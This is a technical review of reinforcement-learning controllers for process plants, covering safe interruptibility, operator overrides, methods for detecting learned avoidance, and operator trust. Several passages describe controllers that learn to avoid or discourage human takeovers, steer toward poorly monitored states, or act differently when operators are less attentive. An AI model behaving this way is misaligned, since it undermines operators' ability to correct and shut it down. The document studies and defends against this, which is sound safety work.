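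Methods that adjust the policy directly, such as A2C, have a further problem. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that a step contributes nothing to the policy update if an intervention replaced the learner's action, so the policy can stay unreliable in the states where interventions are frequent. But the rewards that follow a takeover still count toward the moves before it, which is presumably how A2C learned to press the button. Such a controller may learn to avoid interventions without learning what the operator wanted. A common remedy is to add a term that trains the controller to imitate the intervention, but how well this works depends on how good the operator's corrections are.

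If a measurement captures the hazard, a controller that ignores overrides can still learn to avoid the hazard from a penalty on that measurement. Suppose the pressure drop is high in half of the changes by route A, and the penalty lowers the reward by 6 each time. Q-learning then values route A at 10 − 3 = 7 and chooses route B. If it finds a gentler version of route A that keeps the pressure drop low and has a reward of 9, it will choose that instead. Ignoring overrides in the value update is reasonable only if the controller learns about the hazard in some way like this.

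A controller can also learn without a task reward. In Frye and Feige's *PARENTING* (2019), a neural network learns from a person's choices between possible actions. In unfamiliar situations it pauses and asks before it acts, and the person later compares recorded clips of its behavior. The network therefore has no reward to lose when it is interrupted. Frye and Feige report that this method solved the relevant safety problems in Leike and colleagues' grids, but they tested it with a program that always gave perfect answers in place of a person. On a column, the closest equivalent would be an advisory period in which operators choose between proposed moves.

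### Where the proofs stop

The proofs for Q-learning and the two versions of SARSA assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action. A column's temperatures and flows are continuous, so its controller needs a neural network or another method that estimates the value of an untried action from the values of similar ones. Rainbow's result is encouraging, but it was obtained on a grid of at most ten by ten squares, which is much simpler than a column.

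The requirement to try everything may be harder to meet. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) shows how a supervisor's rule can satisfy or violate it. If the rule forbids two moves to the right in a row, a learner on a grid can still try moving right from any square, provided its previous move was not to the right. If the rule allows a move to the right only after two moves up, the learner can never try moving right from the bottom two rows. Chen derives an exact condition for when such a rule leaves the best policy learnable, but only for deterministic, fully known processes.

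A column controller's state includes its recent moves, so the same temperature reached in two different ways counts as two states. If operators always override the controller in one of those states, it never tries its own action there.

This matters most for offline training. If operators always take over on route A when the pressure drop is high, the records for that state contain only the slower procedure, worth 4. Conservative and implicit Q-learning, which both avoid unrecorded actions, would value that state at about 4 and route A at about 7, and choose route B. Although they are off-policy methods, overrides would affect them here much as they affect Empirical SARSA. Engineers should check for this on a simulator before they rely on either method to be unaffected by overrides.

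Deleting the runs that contain a takeover can make the bias worse. The Alignment Forum post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which deletion leads the learner to choose an action that makes interruptions more likely. The same can happen in the grade-change example. Suppose half of the changes by route A run into an upset, and nobody, including the controller, could earn more than 4 after an upset. Route A is then worth 7 on average. If the engineers delete every run with a takeover, only the runs worth 10 remain, so the controller chooses route A and causes more upsets.

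### When several controllers learn

Many plants have several controllers that affect one another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that one controller can learn from another's overrides. In its example, two self-driving cars follow each other on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but doesn't do so when the second car is too close behind. The second car therefore learns to follow too closely, and the front passenger can still take over but is afraid to brake. In a plant, a column's controller could similarly learn to run in a way that discourages operators from intervening on the next unit.

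El Mhamdi and colleagues changed the definition of safe interruptibility because several learners that adapt to each other may never settle on a best policy. The new definition requires that the learners keep trying every action and that each update, given the current state, actions and estimates, does not depend on how likely interruptions are.

Learners that observe everyone's actions meet this requirement if they use a rule like Q-learning. A learner that observes only its own actions does not meet it, because when an operator overrides the neighboring controller, the learner attributes the resulting change in its reward to the process.

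The remedy is to signal all the controllers whenever anyone overrides one of them, and to leave those steps out of training. Unlike the deletion that caused trouble above, this removes single steps instead of whole runs. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that leaving out these steps is harmless if the chance of an interruption depends only on the current state and actions, and not on what happens next. An operator who takes over because of a radio call about an approaching disturbance violates that condition.

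The remedy also uses up data. If operators control each of ten units 1.6% of the time, independently of one another, the share of steps lost is

1 − 0.984¹⁰ = 15%

and these would include many of the upsets.

The proofs again assume a controller that stores its values in a table. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to future work, but expected that a network might fit too closely to the states that interruptions lead to. They suggested training more often on data from long after the last interruption.

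### Results since 2025

No published test since 2025 appears to have examined whether a controller in an operating plant learns to avoid overrides. Recent work with neural networks mostly addresses related questions, such as what an explicit takeover penalty does. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, for instance, a simulated lander trained only to avoid interventions stayed away from the ground. Direct evidence on the off switch still comes mainly from small grids.

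*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes interruptibility one of its principles for AI agents and recommends that developers build override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop. Even if a controller can't reach its off switch, it can steer the process toward conditions where operators intervene less, so the choice of update rule still matters.

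*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment, which concerns what happens after an override. It used simulated drones whose networks keep a memory of past observations. During an override, the memory continues to update, but on a flight path that the network did not choose. Overrides made the memory less informative about the task and increased the risk of a collision after the drone's own controller took over again. Three redesigned networks received information about the interruption. The best of them had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard network and performed no worse without interruptions.

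A column controller with a memory could have the same weakness, so it may need an input that signals when an operator is in control, even if it should not learn to avoid takeovers. But this signal also creates a separate set of states in which only the operator ever acts. A conservative method would value those states by the rewards the operator earned there, and the controller could learn to avoid them. Engineers who add the signal should therefore test for avoidance again.

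## Reviewing overrides and testing an updated controller

Engineers have to establish why an operator overrode the controller before they train on the override or use it to test for avoidance. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) points out that process plants log manual interventions but rarely analyze them. A reviewer should sort each override into one of four classes and check the classification with a second reviewer and a simulation before anyone changes the controller.

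### Sorting the overrides

The raw log is far too long to read. In *Workflow mining of operator audit trails*, Schmidt, Gärtler and colleagues worked with a medium-sized power plant whose historian stores about 80 million events a year. They group operator actions that are close together in time into one case and compare the signals just before it with their normal values, which suggests what triggered it. A reviewer can work from these cases and their possible triggers, along with the override record.

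| Verdict | What the evidence suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | The controller would probably have let the column cross a limit | Add a constraint if the controller lacked that limit; otherwise use the case as a training example |
| Unneeded | The controller would have stayed within every limit | Leave the controller alone and explain its behavior to the operators |
| Unrelated | The cause was practice, maintenance, or a faulty valve or sensor | Repair any fault; otherwise change nothing |
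| Undecidable | Records are missing, or plausible simulations disagree | Change nothing yet and keep the case |

Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, found three meanings of "needed" in the literature on automatic emergency braking: the driver would want the intervention, the situation is dangerous by some measure, or a collision would otherwise occur. If a column's operator wanted less steam while the pressure drop was above its alarm limit, but the column would not have flooded, the override was needed in the first two senses but not in the third. The table uses the third, with a crossed limit in place of a collision. A site can choose differently, but it should write down its definition before the review starts.

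Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report when the cars leave autonomous mode, but they have no common definitions to follow. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) analyzed 14,778 of these reports from 2022 and 2023. Human drivers had initiated about 86% of the disengagements, many out of caution. Each company decided what to report, and Waymo left out cases in which its simulations showed that nothing bad would have happened. The reports contained only 542 distinct descriptions, so most repeated a stock phrase.

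A severity rating helps reviewers decide which overrides to examine first. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), safety drivers stepped in 104 times in the mildest class, 22 times in the next, and once in each of the two most serious classes.

### How well reviewers agree

The second reviewer should work from the same records without seeing the first verdict. A site with too many overrides to review them all twice could give a second review to every case that would change the controller and a random fifth of the rest.

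The share of identical verdicts exaggerates agreement when one verdict is very common. Suppose two reviewers agree on 80 of 100 overrides, and each calls 70 of them unneeded and 30 needed. By chance alone they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

(0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Krippendorff's alpha has the same two reference points and also works for three or more reviewers.

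Betschinske and Peters ran the closest test from driving. Three automotive engineers watched replays of 204 events in which a simulated braking system would have intervened. They rated how critical each event was, whether a collision would have followed and whether the intervention was correct. Their agreement (alpha) was between 0.64 and 0.71, around the lower end of what researchers usually accept, and all three gave the same answer in 69% to 73% of events. The engineers saw only a top-down view, which probably lowered their agreement.

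Reviewers tend to agree less when they have to infer more. In *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements*, two physicians reviewed how clinicians had responded to alerts. Their kappa was 0.96 for whether the clinician had acted and 0.85 for the type of action, but only 0.45 for the clinician's reason for changing nothing. Plant reviewers will probably also agree more about what an operator did than about why, so they need the operator's stated reason. Drivers in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) recorded spoken reasons for their takeovers, and the researchers labeled a reason "unknown" if the driver's intention remained unclear.

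Finding the right moment to intervene is even harder. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, asked three people to mark where someone should have interrupted a software agent during a 56-step task. They used the same written instructions but marked 8, 6 and 15 steps, and no step was marked by all three. Their agreement was low (alpha = 0.047). This result comes from a single task, but it is a reason to give reviewers specific overrides to judge instead of asking them to search a whole shift for moments when the operator should have acted.

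Hospitals have more experience with such reviews because doctors often override automatic medication warnings. Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewers' agreement on whether an override was appropriate, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found a lower kappa of 0.71. Reviewers of medication warnings can often consult published guidelines, whereas a plant has to write its own criteria.

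In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the reviewers did not know how often each doctor overrode warnings, and a third reviewer helped to settle disagreements. A plant could copy both precautions. If its reviewers still disagree, the right verdict is "undecidable".

### Hindsight and successful takeovers

Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once people know how it ended. A related error, outcome bias, leads them to judge a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker knew. PSNet's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011) summarizes an experiment in which anesthesiologists reviewed pairs of cases that were identical except for the harm to the patient. They were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the harm was severe.

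Experts show the bias too. In *Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025), 212 people read descriptions of hospital incidents with different endings. On a five-point scale, they rated staff responsibility at 2.99 when the patient suffered little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died. Patient-safety experts did the same, but less strongly. The effect was larger in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, where 62 supervisors scored the same decisions by trainee doctors at 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one.

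In a plant, a successful takeover removes the evidence that it was needed. The operator cuts the steam, the pressure drop across the column falls, and a reviewer who sees the whole chart may conclude that nothing was wrong. An operator who waits until the column floods leaves much clearer evidence of the need to intervene. Reviewers who rely on outcomes will therefore classify the best-timed takeovers as unneeded, and the controller will not learn from them.

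PSNet advises hiding the outcome from reviewers and having an independent panel assess the process. For the 02:14 takeover in the example record, the reviewer would first see only the data up to that time and judge whether taking over was reasonable. The reviewer would then see the simulation and judge whether the takeover was needed. The two judgments can differ because an operator may respond sensibly to a warning that turns out to be harmless.

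### Simulating the run without the takeover

Engineers estimate what the controller would have done by restoring the simulator to the state just before the takeover and letting the controller continue. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* uses a similar method to screen proposed actions on a simulated chemical plant. The method copies the plant's exact state and runs two six-hour simulations, one with the action and one without. It rejects the action if the plant trips only in the run with the action, or trips more than six minutes earlier in that run. For an override, one run would use the operator's actions and the other would use the controller's.

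The run with the operator's actions should come first because its outcome is known. If the simulator cannot reproduce the recovery recorded in the historian, its prediction for the controller deserves little confidence. Even a good simulator will be less accurate than the one in that study, which had access to the plant's exact state and future disturbances.

Waymo has used such simulations on a large scale. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving, most of it with a person ready to take over. In simulation, more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts, compared with 18 real ones, so counting only real contacts would have missed most of the total. The researchers call individual results "informative, but not definitive".

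They simulated each event with the software running at the time. Developers had improved newer software using lessons from the same events, so its results could have been misleading. An engineer who wants to know whether a takeover was needed should likewise use the controller version the operator took over from.

The simulation also has to model how the rest of the plant responds. In one of Waymo's examples, a person takes over from a car that is slowing unnecessarily, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. Replaying that driver's recorded path behind a car that does slow down produces a false collision. On a column, the recorded feed can usually be reused, but the recorded reflux may be another controller's response to the operator's cut in steam, so the simulation has to recalculate it.

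A single run gives a yes-or-no answer, which may depend on small details. *Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025) varies the other driver's reaction and reports probabilities instead. For example, one conflict between a car and a cyclist had a 20% chance of causing injury, a 30% chance of causing only damage and a 50% chance of ending without contact. Engineers could similarly vary the feed composition and the simulator's parameters. A 30% chance of flooding would be ample reason to take over, so the threshold for calling an override "needed" should be well below 50%. If the chance is 30% with one plausible feed composition and 1% with another, the case is undecidable until the column's actual feed is known.

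### Signs of learned avoidance

To detect overrides that a controller has learned to prevent, engineers have to compare longer periods before and after an update, because sorting individual overrides cannot reveal them.

The clearest warning sign is a fall in overrides without a matching fall in hazards. To detect it, engineers need a measure of hazards that does not depend on what operators notice. One such measure is the number of times the pressure drop comes within 5 mbar of flooding. Engineers should define the measure before the update and calculate it from sensors that the controller cannot adjust.

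Another sign is a shift toward conditions that operators monitor poorly. The column might spend more hours just below an alarm limit, or run closer to a limit when an analyzer is out of service. Reviewers should compare periods with similar feeds and production rates, because a new product grade can cause the same shift.

A controller may also behave differently when operators are paying less attention, but only if its inputs contain some clue to this, such as the time of day or how quickly someone acknowledges alarms. Engineers can test this offline by giving it the same process state twice and changing only that input. If the proposed steam flow rises from 10.0 to 10.6 t/h when the clock changes from 14:00 to 03:00, the controller has learned to respond to the time. There may be a harmless reason, such as cooler air at night improving condensation. If the difference remains when the controller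 also receives the air temperature, engineers should probably remove the clock input.

### An update with fewer overrides

Suppose engineers compare 1,000 hours of automatic operation before an update with 1,000 after it. They would normally have the counts in the first two rows of the table. To fill in the other two rows, they would have to link the records and simulate the overrides.

| Per 1,000 automatic hours | Before | After |
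|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 20 | 6 |
| Approaches to a safety limit | 8 | 11 |
| Approaches in which the operator intervened | 6 | 2 |
| Other overrides that prevented an approach, according to simulation | 9 | 2 |

The override count fell by a factor of 3.3 (95% interval 1.3 to 8.3), a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance if the overrides were independent. The count alone doesn't establish success, because learned avoidance could lower it just as much.

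Approaches to a limit rose by 38%, but the interval for the ratio runs from 0.55 to 3.4, so the true rate could have fallen by almost half or more than tripled. These counts do not establish whether the update was harmful or safe.

If the rates stayed at 8 and 11, the engineers would need about 8,200 hours of data, or almost a year, from each version before the interval excluded "no change". They would therefore also need older records from before the update.

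Counting events within a wider margin would give an answer sooner. If the column came within 10 mbar of flooding 80 times before the update and 110 times after it, the ratio would be the same but the interval would narrow to 1.03–1.83. But this only helps if the milder events predict the serious ones. Roy-Singh and colleagues warn that establishing such a link for collisions takes a lot of data and that causation is hard to prove.

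Linking the two records also shows that operators intervened in six of eight approaches before the update and in two of 11 after it. Chance would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. The engineers should look at the nine approaches without an intervention. If the pressure drop rose slowly while staying below its alarm limit, avoidance becomes more likely. If the alarms sounded and the operators decided to wait, something else explains the fall in interventions.

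The last row changes the comparison between the controllers. Without operators, the old version would have approached a limit 8 + 9 = 17 times and the new one 11 + 2 = 13 times. The new controller may therefore be safer, even though the plant came close to its limits more often after the update. Operators had prevented nine of 17 approaches before the update but only two of 13 after it. These counts are small, so the engineers should repeat the comparison on a simulator, where they can test both versions on the same upsets.

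### Tests before the controller returns to service

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on past upsets | Poor handling of known hazards, at no risk to the plant | New kinds of upset, and errors in the simulator |
| Advisory mode | Poor proposals under current conditions | Where the column would go if it followed the proposals |
| Random audit of hours without an override | Hazards that operators missed or tolerated | Rare hazards, unless the sample is large |

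Replay should come first because it is the easiest way to find a serious fault. The replayed upsets should include some that engineers kept out of training, since the controller may have learned the right response only to those it trained on. They should also include disturbances that correct themselves. In five of the 13 scenarios in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, the basic loops keep the plant within its limits for 48 hours, and the right decision is to do nothing.

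In advisory mode, the updated controller proposes actions while the old controller or the operators run the column. This tests it on the current feed and equipment, and operators can object before anything happens. But its proposals never affect the column, so a controller that would gradually move the column toward a poorly monitored state may look fine at every step.

Without audits of quiet hours, reviewers see only what operators noticed. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* used a similar design in a hospital, reviewing 200 medication warnings that doctors had overridden and 182 that they had not. Before putting the updated controller into service, a plant can audit the old version's hours and any trial period of the new one. If approaches occur 11 times per 1,000 hours, a random sample of 60 hours has about an even chance of containing none. Engineers should therefore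 search the whole historian for hazards they can define and use the audit to look for those they have not thought of. Part of the sample should come from conditions that have become more common since the update.

An update that passes all three checks still carries some risk, so the engineers should decide in advance what would make them restore the old version. Suppose they choose to restore it after nine approaches to a limit within the first 500 automatic hours. If the update left the rate at the old 8 per 1,000 hours, the chance of reaching nine would be about 2%. If the update doubled the rate, the chance would be about 41%, so they would miss more than half of such updates. A lower threshold would catch more bad updates but also reject more good ones.

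## Judging operator trust from override behavior

Override records measure only reliance, which is behavior such as leaving the controller on. They don't measure trust, the operator's expectation that the controller will run the column well, or trustworthiness, which is how well it would actually run the column, including during upsets. Fewer overrides after an update therefore don't alone show that operators have come to trust the controller.

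An operator who distrusts a controller may leave it on because the shift is too busy for manual control, and one who trusts it may switch it off to stay in practice. *Humans and Automation* calls relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". According to *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), disuse occurs when operators trust the automation less than its capabilities warrant, and misuse when they trust it more. Operators' trust should therefore match what the controller can do, which sometimes means lowering that trust.

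### The pasteurization experiments

Lee and Moray studied how operators of a simulated pasteurization plant chose between manual and automatic control, and how their trust and control strategies changed when faults occurred. They proposed that the choice depends on operators' trust in the automatic controller and their confidence in running the plant by hand. Operators tend to use automatic control when their trust exceeds their self-confidence, and manual control when the reverse is true.

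*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reported four experiments on such a plant, which had three automatic controllers. Faults affected trust in the trial where they occurred and in several later ones. A time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. The model also described operators' behavior under different faults, and their biases corresponded to their general attitudes toward automation.

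A simple model of this kind is

A(t) = φA(t−1) + b(T − C) + k

where A is the share of time in automatic, T is trust, C is self-confidence and k is the operator's bias. The factor φ describes how strongly operators stick with what they did before, and b how strongly they respond to the difference between T and C.

Suppose two operators rate their trust in the column's controller at 7 out of 10. One rates their confidence in their own manual control at 9 and the other at 4. The model predicts more takeovers from the more confident operator, although both trust the controller equally.

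Self-confidence can also change while trust stays the same. Plant operators who notice that they are losing skill, like the students in the study that Chemical Processing reported, may override the controller less often because they doubt themselves, even if they trust it no more than before.

The factor φ affects how soon after a repair engineers can see its effect on operators' use of the controller. If φ is 0.8 per shift and the repair raises trust at once, 49% of the eventual change in use will have occurred after three shifts and 89% after ten. The real delay is probably longer because trust itself recovers gradually.

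These experiments are good evidence that overrides depend on more than trust, but the sizes of the effects may differ in a working plant, where operators have years of experience and share the controller with other crews. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, also used a simulated pasteurizer and found that trust ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, in 2021, and classes it as failed. The attempt contradicted Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops, in which it starts with faith in the machine, and suggested that dependability may matter more at the start.

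### Testbeds for operators supervising MPC

A pasteurizer with three separate controllers is easier to follow than an MPC that moves many variables together. Ranjan and Kaisare of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras presented a simulator for studying operators who supervise an MPC in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control*, at a 2020 meeting of chemical engineers.

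The simulated plant has two reactors and a separator, with nine measurements and nine valves. It turns A into the product B, but at high temperatures B turns into an unwanted byproduct, C. The MPC controls the product's composition by giving temperature setpoints to PI loops. Operators see a typical control-room display and a second screen that lists the MPC's actions in a table. The researchers can add disturbances and equipment failures.

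The testbed logs every keystroke, mouse movement and click. It also works with eye trackers and electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity in the brain. These data could show whether an operator looked at the MPC's screen before switching it off, which a plant's override record does not. Ranjan and Kaisare planned to report how different people interacted with the controller, but their published abstract contains no results. *A Test Environment to Evaluate the Integration of Operators* (Lindscheid, Bremer and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar, earlier environment with an editor for trying out new displays. Its abstract does not report any results with operators either.

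Later work at IIT Madras tried to make the MPC easier to understand. In *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology*, Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2024) trained a neural network to imitate an MPC on a simulated reactor. They then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to calculate how much each measurement contributed to a control move. When the feed concentration changed, SHAP correctly attributed the largest share of the move to it and none to the feed temperature.

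The explanation describes the imitating network, which may differ from the MPC. *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches* (Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan, 2024) acknowledges that this approach can lose critical information and proposes applying the method directly to the MPC. Neither paper tests whether the explanations change operators' trust or their decisions to take over.

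*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a control-room experiment in which 47 participants handled problems in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with an AI that gave advice but did not control the plant, and some without it. The AI improved performance and reduced workload. The researchers report better situational awareness in some scenarios but warn that it could also fall and that people could rely on the AI too much. A statistical model used process data and participants' actions to predict, with 95.8% accuracy, whether a person would handle an upset successfully. If this worked on a real plant, interaction logs could give early warning that an operator was not ready to take over.

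### Why operators switch controllers off

Field observations show that an override often has a cause other than a general lack of trust. *Understanding your user* (Husøy, Enkerud and Graven, 2013) describes visits by researchers from the automation supplier ABB to five oil and gas sites in Norway and India. Two or three researchers spent three or four days in each control room. Several times they saw operators switch an MPC to manual, bring the process to a more stable state and hand control back. The operators were clearly uncomfortable with what the MPC was doing, but they trusted it enough to return control.

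An MPC's correct moves can look like mistakes. *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, describes a paper dryer in which two steam pressures control moisture at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and one steam pressure reaches its limit. With separate loops, one moisture returns to its setpoint and the other stays off target. The MPC lets the first moisture fall below its setpoint because this brings the other closer to target. An operator used to separate loops may think the MPC has overreacted.

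Forbes and colleagues write that operators may switch off an MPC whenever they do not understand it, possibly for the rest of the shift. They recommend showing operators the MPC's predictions for the process and which limits are active. Many sites could improve their displays without much difficulty, since the Center for Operator Performance has found that displays for advanced control are usually poor and designed for engineers.

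The table sorts the reasons that Boder and these other practitioners give.

| Reason for switching off or clamping | What it mainly concerns | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The controller lacks a limit that operators watch | Missing constraint | Add the limit |
| The model no longer fits the process, or fits only at some feed rates | Fault | Update the model or use several |
| The tuning gives the wrong variables priority, or the optimizer pushes toward the wrong limits | Fault | Correct the weights or the objective |
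| A calculated estimate of product quality is poor | Fault | Check the estimate against laboratory samples |
| One part of a large controller works badly | Fault, made worse by the design | Split the controller into smaller ones |
| The operator was absent for the training or is new to the panel | Training | Train every shift, at the panel and on a simulator |
| A correct move looks wrong | Trust and understanding | Show predictions and discuss examples |
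| The operator prefers to run the unit | Self-confidence or habit | Show what the controller gains, and allow practice |
| The controller does not make the work easier | Usefulness | Choose a task that operators want to hand over |

Only the row about correct moves that look wrong describes a clear case of too little trust. If the controller has a fault or lacks a limit, distrust is justified, and persuading operators to leave the controller on would make the plant less safe. But distrust caused by a faulty model can continue after the model is repaired, so one reason for overriding can lead to another.

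Control Global's *Reimagine the advanced process control paradigm* (2018) gives another reason large controllers are hard to trust. Operators usually manage a process with far fewer variables than the dozens in a typical model predictive controller, so they have no simple mental picture to compare its moves with.

Training seems to help operators use MPC. Forbes and colleagues, some of whom worked at Saudi Aramco (more than 100 MPCs at 20 facilities), saw clearly better use at facilities where operators attended basic training and communicated well with engineers. They give no figures, and those facilities may also have maintained their controllers better.

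### Warranted trust and complacency

To judge whether operators rely on a controller appropriately, engineers have to compare what the operators did with what the process required. In the next table, "needed" again means that the column would have crossed a limit without an override.

| | Override needed | Override not needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator overrides** | Justified intervention | Possible disuse, but also practice, maintenance or reasonable caution |
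| **Operator does not override** | Possible complacency, or the operator had no way of knowing | Warranted reliance |

A low override rate means that most hours fall in the bottom row, but it does not show how they are split between that row's two cells. Suppose operators at two plants each made four overrides in 100 shifts, all of them needed. The first plant had no other hazards. The second had 12 more that nobody acted on, and in each case either an interlock stopped the hazard or the column crossed its limit. The override rates are identical, and a review of the overrides alone would find no fault with the operators at either plant. Yet operators at the second plant responded to only four of 16 hazards, or 25%.

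Experimental evidence suggests that such lapses are likely when automation behaves consistently. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

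After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than those whose automation varied in reliability. In a separate test, where monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either kind of automation. Complacency therefore depended on having other work to do as well as on the automation.

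Plant operators usually have other work. At all five sites that Husøy and colleagues visited, operators multitasked a lot during normal operation, such as by filling a tank while starting up wells and helping a field operator test gas detectors. A column's controller may also run for months without a serious failure, so operators have far longer than 20 minutes to become complacent. The effect could still be smaller in a plant, because operators have alarms and more time to respond than the participants had. However, Forbes and colleagues describe something similar in industry, where some operators leave all responsibility to the MPC and blame it for every problem.

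Warnings can help, but too many false ones lead to disuse, as *Humans and Automation* points out. The problem is hard to avoid when hazards are rare. Suppose a hazard occurs in 2 of 1,000 hours, and a warning system detects 95% of hazards but gives a false alarm in 2% of the other hours. Operators will get about ten false alarms for every real one. They could understandably ignore the warnings, and an engineer might mistake this for trust in the controller.

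### When time in automatic becomes a target

Managers who want operators to use a controller may set a target for its service factor. Operators who distrust the controller can meet the target by leaving it on and clamping its limits. Boder describes the result as a kind of setpoint control. The same thing happened to the refinery's optimizer, though Boder does not mention a target there.

Suppose operators switch an MPC off for 120 of 700 hours and leave all eight of its manipulated variables free for the rest. The service factor and the effective utilization, which also accounts for clamps, are both 83%. The site then sets a target of 95% for the service factor. Over the next 700 hours, operators leave the MPC on for 672 hours but clamp four variables for 300 of them. The monthly report shows an improvement because the service factor rises to 96%, but the controller is doing less than before,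 with effective utilization down to 75%.

The target also makes the records less useful. A shutdown happens at a particular minute, so engineers know which moment to investigate, whereas a clamp may stay in place for weeks after its cause has gone. In the worst case, operators hesitate to take over during a real hazard because doing so would count against their crew.

*APC Metrics*, a page by the consultancy APC Performance, also recommends measuring how much the manipulated variables move. This measure could become a target too, and a crew could meet it by letting the controller make pointless moves. It is safer to use all these figures only to find controllers that need attention, and not to assess crews.

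A learning controller can have a similar problem if designers include a measure of trust in its score. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes an "operator trust gate" that gives setpoint differences a weight of 50% in a composite score, because even a better policy fails if operators keep overriding it. Small differences may well make a controller easier to accept, but a controller can also score well by doing little that is new, and a correct move like the one on the paper dryer would count against it.

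### The ENEOS case

The controller at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant is a useful field case because operators have relied on it for years. Nearly everything known about it comes from the plant's owner and the supplier, Yokogawa.

The companies chose a task that operators wanted to give up. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said in the sponsored Control Global article that the companies did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked well. They looked for a process with frequent operator actions, useful data and a real effect on stability, quality and energy use. On the butadiene column, operators had to keep the liquid level stable while using as much waste heat as possible, and earlier attempts to automate the two valves had failed.

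This choice made operators more likely to rely on the AI controller, whatever they thought of it. The controller took over a tiring job, and a member of the plant's staff told Yokogawa that a person cannot operate both valves at once. In Lee and Moray's terms, the operators' self-confidence in manual control was probably low, so even moderate trust could have been enough for them to leave the controller on.

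The handover took place in stages. After the simulator training, engineers checked the AI's actions, safety and likely energy savings. If they could not easily explain its behavior or the savings were unclear, they went back to training. Sakura said the six-month advisory period that followed helped operators understand and trust the model. Once the AI controlled the valves directly, it had to stay within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks remained active, and operators could return to conventional control.

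The companies report that the AI produced no off-spec product during its first 35 days. Over the following year, it coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. It keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the staff hope to reduce the deviation to about 2%. According to Sakura, the model had still caused no problems by 2026.

Yokogawa said in its 2023 announcement that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but its later account of the project describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown. If operators were getting used to a revised controller, their growing comfort may partly reflect the revision.

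Staff rated their confidence in the AI at "100%", but they were speaking to its supplier about a project that had won them a company award. They also said that they could always go back to the current model if a new one failed, so some of their confidence came from having that fallback. The companies have not published the number of takeovers since the first 35 days, the hours the controller was off or any ratings from individual operators. The case is strong evidence that operators will rely on a learning controller for years, but much weaker evidence of how well their trust matches its abilities.

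### Measures that support a judgment of trust

No single measure covers attitude, behavior and the controller's abilities, so a plant needs several.

| Measure | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate and effective utilization | How far operators rely on the controller | Why they do |
| Stated reasons for overrides | Whether the cause was distrust, a fault, training or practice | Reasons that operators are unaware of or keep to themselves |
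| Needed overrides, both made and missed | Whether reliance suits the controller's abilities | Hazards too rare to appear in the records |
| Ratings of trust and self-confidence | The attitudes themselves | What operators would do in an upset |
| How often operators check the controller's displays | Signs of distrust or fading attention | Whether something else, such as an upset, caused the change |
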